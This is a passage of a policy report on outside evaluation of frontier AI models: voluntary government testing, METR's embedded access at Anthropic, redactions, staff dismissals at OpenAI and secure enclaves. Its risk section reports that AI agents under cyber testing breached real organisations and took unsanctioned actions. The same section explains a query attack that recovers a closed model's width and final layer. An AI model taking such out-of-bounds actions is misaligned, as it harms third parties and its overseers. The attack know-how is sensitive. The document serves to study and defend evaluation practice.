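The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law. As of May, lawmakers had drafted legislation to give it one but had not passed any. CAISI therefore cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or stop a release after a bad result. Other parts of the government can put pressure on a developer. In June 2026, for example, an export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off two models. Such measures do not depend on a CAISI evaluation or a published threshold, so a developer cannot easily predict what test result would lead to one.

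A day before the May agreements, there were reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The executive order Trump signed on 2 June led instead to a voluntary scheme. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that in early August the White House completed a framework for testing, before wide release, whether the most advanced US models can carry out cyberattacks. An official said talks on next steps were under way.

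On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft was not included. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the Accord as covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor could check whether a company follows its own testing procedures without testing a model or having access to a version that does not refuse requests.

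### State laws

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not give evaluators a right to access any version of a model, and a developer can comply by reporting that no outsiders took part. It may still create some pressure to use outside evaluators, because customers and journalists can compare developers' reports.

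New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with evaluators. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, giving those developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Certification could give developers a reason to open their models to testing. But if several bodies competed for developers' business, some might ask for less access to win it, so the state would need to check the quality of their tests.

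### The United Kingdom and the dispute with Washington

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, yet it has carried out some of the most informative tests described so far. Developers have given it unreleased models and switched off the models' safeguards. This arrangement has worked because developers find AISI's expertise useful. But it also means AISI depends on them, and on the US government, since the leading developers are American.

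On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Neither company had confirmed the request when the article appeared. Kelly adds that Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time within a month.

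A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, AISI's earlier tests of American models before release must have followed a US review or been exceptions. The US and Britain can both review a model, but both reviews have to fit into the time before release. If the US authorities finish a day before the launch, AISI may be left with only the public product to test. The request also shows that a voluntary system can fail even when neither the evaluator nor the developer wants to end it.

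The restriction seems to have been brief. The Telegraph said on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give AISI early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. On 1 December, AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had tested with the safeguards disabled. This fits the reported reversal but does not show how long before release AISI received the model. The reported reversal would not stop Washington from making the same request again.

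## Outside evaluators working inside the company

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer sends it one. In October 2026 Anthropic tried a closer arrangement and gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and access to its internal systems. An evaluator who works through an interface sees only the version the developer has connected to it. She may not know which other snapshots exist, what the developer's own tests found, or whether employees already use a more capable model, all of which an evaluator working among the staff can ask about.

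### From the interface to the office

METR began working inside AI companies in stages. After its first pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic, it wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it wanted formal arrangements and access commitments from developers but did not yet have them. In 2025 it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. The public version of the report included much of the evidence METR considered, such as capability scores, a pilot alignment audit and the observed behaviour of deployed models. Such a review mainly checks whether the developer's evidence supports its argument.

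For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought. METR used this access to assess the risks from misaligned agents that the companies were running internally.

A May 2026 review shows the limits of working from a developer's documents. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models carried very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's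 report alone. METR could find the survey's faults from the documents, but it needed Anthropic's staff and data to get better evidence.

After its agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### Anthropic's three tiers

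In September 2026 Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment, and it announced the details on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

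NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, describes three tiers that Anthropic was still developing.

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish | Who was in it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Their findings, without approval; Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public | No evaluator named |
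| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would then consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said its partnerships with organisations other than METR were at an early stage and gave them more limited rights.

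The third tier also depends on what employees are willing to tell METR. Anthropic encourages them to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

NDTV reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture, whereas UA.News lists these as categories that Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. The difference matters most for architecture, because an evaluator who wants to read or steer a model's activations needs to know something about its layers. The restriction NDTV describes could hinder that work, while a limit on publication would not.

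Anthropic's own teams have tested helpful-only models, so access equivalent to theirs ought to include such versions.

### METR's own terms

On 14 October, a day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its terms for working with developers. It asked them to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of access. Under these terms, a developer can still remove information from a report, but METR can disclose the removal and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. METR therefore opens its reports with a statement about redactions. In the one for the four-company pilot, it said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

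Anthropic's third tier gives METR most of this and adds the right to dispute a redaction publicly, provided METR doesn't reveal the withheld information. The company also says it cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. These terms were negotiated. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

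### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

When Anthropic announced the tiers, METR was already working there on a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 person-weeks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the work began well before the company's embedded programme and is separate from it. The study is still an unusually detailed example of what an evaluator can learn from deep access.

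Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of progress in pre-training and reinforcement learning, computing and headcount figures, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list at length. Anthropic held back a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. METR had far more information for this project than an outside tester usually gets, but its findings can't show what the models could be made to do because it didn't test them.

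METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = growth in AECI per year since October 2025 / growth in AECI per year before

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
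| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It covers only well-specified tasks, and not every member of METR's team agreed with it.

The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR said the estimate may be lower, at 1.4, with all developers' models because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks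 than its rivals' models.

The unreleased models changed the estimate little compared with the width of the interval. According to thezvi, an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards was about 1.7, and adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. But the internal models helped METR interpret the data. From released models alone, a sceptic could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. The later internal models made a lasting change more plausible.

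METR's other evidence is harder to interpret. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, employees reported that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even an accurate figure of 12 would be compatible with a company that moves only twice as fast. Suppose a share f of the time needed to improve a model goes on work that AI speeds up 12 times, and nothing else changes. Then

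overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

The overall speedup is 2 when f is about 55%. The other 45% could be time spent waiting for training runs to finish.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR also found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This is a good argument for deep access, since METR would have reached a different conclusion if it had stopped earlier. But more detail might have changed its conclusion again, so there is reason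 not to rely on it heavily.

These findings matter for worst-case testing because evaluators leave a safety margin to cover improvements made before the next test. If progress becomes twice as fast, a margin meant to last six months lasts three. At 1.3 times the old pace it lasts a little over four and a half months, and at 3 times it lasts two. These figures assume that dangerous capabilities grow at the same rate as benchmark scores, which METR's assessment did not test.

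Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, which is when any risk from internal use begins.

### The private and public risk reports

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company knew. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less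 than two".

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false. But a reader could reasonably take "not yet" to mean that the company was comfortably below 2, when the question was still open in the private report. An outsider with only the public report could not have noticed the difference.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR had mostly criticised the quality of Anthropic's evidence. With access to the private report and the underlying data, it could question whether the company had correctly placed its models below a threshold.

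Both the assessment and the review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date the review covers. Anthropic had completed at least two more training runs by then. METR's terms include timely publication, which matters more as AI progress speeds up.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR submitted a full version of about 100 pages. The assessment states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions also covered METR's detailed description of the data it had seen.

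Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

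METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic's argument is stronger here than it would be for most safety findings, because an account of what speeds up AI research is useful to anyone who wants to speed it up. But safety and commercial interest favour the same redactions, so a reader can't tell which was the reason for a particular one. The argument also applies only to publication, not to sharing the full version confidentially with a government institute or a second evaluator, either of which could check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. Thezvi goes further and suggests that the US Congress subpoena the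 company.

METR's embedded team has better stated terms, since Anthropic says it can require only narrowly defined redactions. If UA.News lists all the permitted categories, they would not cover much of what Anthropic removed in November, such as staff surveys, which are neither customer data nor a description of the model's architecture. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator will show whether Anthropic keeps to these terms when the evidence is this sensitive.

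### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them

An evaluator with excellent access may still not be independent. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition more clearly than most contractors could. It accepts no payment for the work, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. For the November assessment, METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data.

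METR depends on developers for access, which it can't get elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and experts told Reuters that this made evaluators' independence a concern. A developer can influence a report without vetoing it, because an evaluator who expects to be replaced by a more agreeable one next time may soften her conclusions. METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, which is some evidence that it hasn't softened its own. This may be harder for less well-known evaluators, because nobody would notice if they weren't invited back.

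Accenture has a commercial interest that METR lacks. The consultancy helps businesses adopt AI, including Anthropic's models, so bad news about Claude could hurt its sales. A company of Accenture's size would not depend on Anthropic financially, so it could meet Anthropic's criterion and still have a conflict of interest. A stricter rule would make evaluators disclose all their business with the developer and would bar the staff who do the evaluation from selling the developer's products.

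Six people are also too few to keep watch over a whole company of Anthropic's size, though they can investigate selected questions thoroughly. The November project took a little over half a person-year to study one question, with a lot of help from Anthropic's staff. At that rate, six people could complete about eleven such projects a year, and fewer if they also had to respond to incidents and new models.

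EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Work inside a company is especially hard to repeat, and more staff would not solve that problem. Any competent team can rerun a public benchmark, but repeating METR's assessment requires access to the same data.

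Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. The daily work is similar, since both kinds of examiner read internal records and talk to staff over a long period. But bank examiners work for an authority that the bank did not choose and cannot send away, and that can order the bank to change what it does. METR has no such powers. Its main advantage over a bank examiner is that it can publish, whereas examiners' findings are generally confidential. METR's influence therefore depends largely on what it can tell the public, so redactions weaken it more than they would weaken a regulator.

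### OpenAI and the dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that the company would follow Anthropic in expanding access for outside evaluators. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ, two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that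 OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang warned remaining employees that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

OpenAI denies this account. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had discussed in their open letter, but did not say what the breach was. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety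 organisation, and that OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons not to describe a personnel matter, but without details nobody outside the company can check its claim. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, so cautious employees will say less. An embedded evaluator needs those conversations to learn which documents to request.

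In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, and Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to embedding outside assessors. It said it was finalising contracts with them and would announce details in the coming weeks, but as of 9 October it had not named any. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had made a looser pledge, through the White House Accord, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

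A contract could reduce employees' uncertainty by stating which subjects they may discuss with evaluators, allowing interviews without a manager present, and requiring the company to give written reasons if it disciplines someone over such a conversation. METR already asks for private interviews in its terms.

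## Risks of deep access and ways to contain them

OpenAI said the three researchers it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information. Whether or not they did, a developer that works closely with outsiders has to consider what they might take with them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and 39 experts to rate how much each kind of access adds to each security risk. It rates the ability to change a model's weights as the most dangerous kind of access overall, and ordinary queries and evaluation results as among the least dangerous.

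These ratings are expert judgements, and the project had Google's support. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical, and most of their real examples did not involve outside testing. They also do not separately rate queries to a helpful-only model, which evaluators need for most worst-case tests.

### Trade secrets

Some secrets can leak through a model's output probabilities. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed how to work out part of a closed model's design from them. In its last step, a language model turns h internal numbers, written g(p) for a prompt p, into a logit for every token in its vocabulary:

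z = W g(p)

W is a matrix of weights, and h is the model's width, which developers often keep secret. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but each list of logits depends on only h numbers. If h is 4,000, the list for any prompt is a weighted sum of the lists for 4,000 sufficiently varied prompts. An attacker can therefore collect lists until new ones are just weighted sums of those already collected, and the number collected by then is h. The attacker can also recover W from the lists, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

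Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial model that returned all its logits. But some interfaces returned log-probabilities for the K most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker can add the same large bias to K tokens, which pushes them to the top of the list. The bias cancels when the attacker subtracts one result from another:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

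The attacker can recover all the logits relative to one token by keeping that token in every query and changing the others. With 100,000 tokens and K = 5, this takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. An evaluator with full logits, which belong to AL3, would need one query.

The leak is limited, because a model's width and last layer are not enough to run it. A developer can make the attack much harder by not offering biases and log-probabilities together, or by returning only the probabilities of the answer options in a test. OpenAI has offered log-probabilities to ordinary customers, so withholding them from evaluators would protect little.

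Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several developers could also pass on secrets unintentionally. Confidentiality agreements and need-to-know rules reduce this risk. Using a separate team for each developer would reduce it further, but few evaluation organizations have enough staff, and they would lose the chance to compare developers.

### Theft of the weights

In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of LLaMA, a language model, and somebody then published the full weights on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is the closest precedent Hurel and colleagues give for theft through an evaluator. The leak is a strong reason not to send copies to evaluators, but it does little to justify refusing them deep access, because they can run most white-box analyses on the developer's own servers.

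Remote access still carries some risk, because an intruder could steal an evaluator's login and look for a way from that account to the weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, session logs, and a check of the evaluator's security before access begins. These precautions are ordinary, but a small nonprofit may struggle to meet the security standards of a company that expects attacks by foreign states.

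Someone without access to a model's weights can also imitate it by training another model on its answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through OpenAI's ordinary interface. A contract can forbid evaluators to train models on the outputs, and a limit on queries makes large-scale copying harder to hide.

### Misuse of a model without safeguards

An attacker with a login can misuse a model without having the weights needed to copy it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An outsider with a stolen login could do the same. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to extract large amounts of data from its customers' Salesforce accounts.

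A developer can limit the risk of misuse by vetting evaluators, restricting a helpful-only model to the subject of the test, and closing accounts on the day the test ends. Monitoring for misuse is harder because the developer would have to read what evaluators type, and the European Code of Practice generally forbids developers to store or analyse those inputs without permission. The two sides could agree on an automatic monitor that reports suspicious use without showing the developer the rest of the test.

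An evaluator who studies a model's safety filters learns how to get past them, and that knowledge remains useful after her account closes. A serious leak of that knowledge is easier to remedy than a theft of the model's weights, because the developer can retrain the filters but cannot recall the weights.

### Hazardous test results

A successful test can produce something dangerous, such as a working attack on real software or a corrected laboratory protocol. Even a list of failed safeguards could guide an attacker. Hurel and colleagues therefore rate evaluation data as high-risk for accidental exposure, though relatively safe in other respects. They describe an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to anyone. There was no evidence of misuse, and the folder contained nothing as sensitive as a bioweapons test, but the same mistake could expose such a test.

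Proposed safeguards include secure storage, limits on how long evaluators keep transcripts, and a deadline for telling the developer about newly discovered dangerous capabilities. But destroying the transcripts would prevent anyone from checking the grading later. A better arrangement is to keep an encrypted copy with a government institute or another trusted body, and publish the scores and methods without the dangerous details.

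### Staff time and delay

Setting up security controls for outside evaluators takes time from people who are busy in the weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may have nobody with the experience to do this, or nobody with the time. They suggest having one employee coordinate with the evaluators and adopting common standards so that each evaluation doesn't begin with a new negotiation.

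They also argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already undergo outside assessments voluntarily. This shows only that companies find the present amount of access worthwhile. Fine-tuning and white-box work need more support, and a company might agree to a week of queries but refuse a month of custom training. Deeper access need not add much delay if evaluators test checkpoints early and reusable security arrangements are in place by the final weeks before release.

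### When a model acts outside the test

In 2026, models under test also acted against real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches had happened during misconfigured evaluations since April and that Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. Meta and Google had similar cases. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face that summer were also in a cyber evaluation.

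In July, the UK institute, AISI, ran agents with the safety filters off and deliberately gave them internet access. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8% of runs (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 14%). If another test had the same rate and its runs were independent, ten runs would have about a 57% chance (1 − 0.918¹⁰) of at least one such action.

Good elicitation raises the risk that a model does harm outside the test, because it removes refusals and gives the model better tools and more attempts. If evaluators cut the model off from the internet, they may underestimate what an attacker with internet access could do with it.

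Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments. Halting the evaluations removed one source of danger, but it also stopped outsiders from measuring the capability that had caused the trouble. Testing in a simulation, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, avoids real harm, but the model may recognise that it is in a simulation.

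Misconfiguration is the easiest of these problems to address. Before each run, a program can try to reach addresses outside the test network and cancel the run if any respond. If a test needs information from the web, evaluators can supply saved pages or give the agent read-only access to approved sites. They also need a person or program that can stop a run quickly. These measures don't guarantee containment, because a model good enough at hacking to be worth testing may find a flaw in the barrier.

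### How a secure enclave works

A structured interface lets an evaluator request a fixed set of operations on a model that stays on the developer's servers. The evaluator might send training examples and receive access to the resulting model, or send a probe and receive its score. But the developer can see the test questions, and the evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the model it promised.

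A secure enclave can address both problems. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory nobody else can read, including the cloud company that owns the machine. Using hardware like this to protect data during computation is called confidential computing. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an evaluator and a developer can use an enclave:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into it, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signature.
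2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs a report of the hashes, which is called an attestation.
4. The evaluator and the developer each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use. Each also supplies a fresh random number for the report, so that nobody can pass off an old one as new.
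5. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in her encrypted questions and grading code.
6. Both approve the code. The enclave runs it, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

A hash is useful only if somebody can tell which software it belongs to. Ideally, anyone could rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash.

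Step 6 creates another difficulty, because each side may want to hide part of its code as well as its data. The evaluator can't read hidden code to check that it won't copy her questions. Trask and colleagues solve this by allowing hidden sections to call only approved basic operations, such as adding or multiplying arrays. None of these operations can send data out, so the evaluator knows that the hidden section can't transmit anything, even though she doesn't learn how the developer combined them.

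The protection depends on the hardware secrets staying secret, the approved software having no serious flaws, and the chip maker and cloud company not colluding. An enclave can confirm that the weights have a particular hash, but someone must compare that with the hash of the released weights to show that the developer supplied the right model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry for this purpose, where users could check whether the model they are using passed an audit. The proposal includes a prototype on Amazon's cloud.

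Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain dangerous models, because tampering with the test environment would change the hash and stop the run. But in the process they describe, the system measures software when it loads, so it might miss a later change without another measurement. An agent allowed to use the internet could also attack a real company without changing the test environment.

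### The case for mutual privacy

Bucknall and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluation works well only if developers and evaluators can both protect their information. They find that existing arrangements don't do enough for either side and particularly neglect evaluators' privacy.

When an evaluator sends test questions to a developer's server, the questions may end up in training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Some of that data may have come from public benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how often private tests leak.

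If the questions in a worst-case test leak, the model may memorise the answers and look more capable than it is, or a dishonest developer could train it to fail those questions and look less capable. Keeping the questions secret is especially important for a government evaluator, whose questions may contain classified information about weapons.

The usual protection is a contract in which the developer promises not to record the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says such promises have long kept outside tests confidential at Google. An enclave adds protection against mistakes and broken promises, but the contract is still needed to settle who may publish the results.

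Hiding the test from the developer also has drawbacks. The developer can't check whether the questions were fair or the grading correct, and it may need to see a failure to fix it. The evaluator could release a few examples after the test and replace them in the next version. A second evaluator could also check the grading inside the enclave.

### The first tests with secret models

In 2024 Anthropic and AISI tried an enclave with GPT-2, an old public model, and five questions from a public biology dataset. PySyft, software made by the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the exchange. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the trial helped identify missing features but protected no real secrets.

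On 27 August 2026, Google announced a trial in which AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of questions on harmful content in the Singaporean context. The model ran in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip. According to OpenMined, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

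The technical report supports a slightly weaker claim. Google could not rewrite all of the model's code to use only public operations, so the evaluators could not inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation, and outsiders could not independently reproduce every part of the operating system. Google was therefore the model's developer, the cloud provider and part of the verification process, so an evaluator would still have had to trust it to some extent.

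The trial also used only queries and answers, so it didn't test whether outsiders can fine-tune a secret model or read its activations in an enclave. It does show that two organisations can combine a secret model with a secret test. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort to arrange than computing power. They expect larger models to need enclaves that span many machines and plan to work on this next.

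### Looking inside a model without taking it away

Tlaie and Farrell argued in 2025 that evaluators should be able to examine a model's internals and that secure infrastructure could make this acceptable to developers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes an architecture with three parts:

- Enclaves protect the weights and the test during the evaluation.
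- A standard interface lets the evaluator analyse the model's internal computations without seeing its raw weights.
- A controlled exit checks what leaves the enclave and limits how much anyone could extract.

The paper includes a formal threat model that states what attackers could do and what the system must protect. It also analyses the remaining risks and presents three setups that divide trust differently between the participants. It describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested. The claim that the controlled exit bounds extraction therefore applies to a design and has no experimental support yet.

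Capping the amount of data that can leave an evaluation protects a model's weights well, but it protects smaller secrets much less well. Suppose a model has 744 billion weights of one byte each, and each evaluation may release 100 megabytes. An attacker who used the entire allowance for weights would need 7,440 evaluations to extract them all. But the model's width is a single number that would fit in any report, so the kind of data that leaves has to be restricted as well as the amount.

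The limit would also require evaluators to run their probes inside the enclave and take out only the scores. If a model has 80 layers, each with 6,000 activations of two bytes, the activations for one token take up nearly a megabyte, so an allowance of 100 megabytes would cover only about 100 tokens. Keeping the activations inside the enclave is also safer, because someone with enough of a layer's inputs and outputs can work out its weights.

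### How much enclaves slow a test

Enclaves add little delay to some tests. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured less than 1% extra delay for a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs. Trask and colleagues give a figure below 5%, but it comes from Nvidia, not their trial. The confidential-computing company Phala measured larger performance losses on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, from 13% to 22% for some models and up to 25% for others. Phala attributes this to the chips' speed, since they spend less time computing and encrypting data moving in and out therefore takes a larger share of the total time.

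Confidential computing can slow an evaluation, especially when evaluators read the model's internals. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested part of its own design for secure evaluations on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that confidential computing slowed the model by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% when a tool recorded its activations. Both work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform.

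The full slowdown from recording activations is larger than 33.4%, because the recording tool turns off a shortcut that normally lets the processor replay a long sequence of instructions with one command. In a separate set of runs, a task took 0.445 seconds with neither the tool nor an enclave, 1.567 seconds with the tool alone (3.5 times as long), and 2.168 seconds with both (almost five times as long). McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could keep the shortcut for layers that nobody is recording. Until then, evaluators who need activations should record them on a small sample and run the rest of the test without the tool.

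### What has run and what remains a proposal

| Method | Largest public test by early December 2026 | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| A secret test on a secret model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one chip | A model spread over many machines |
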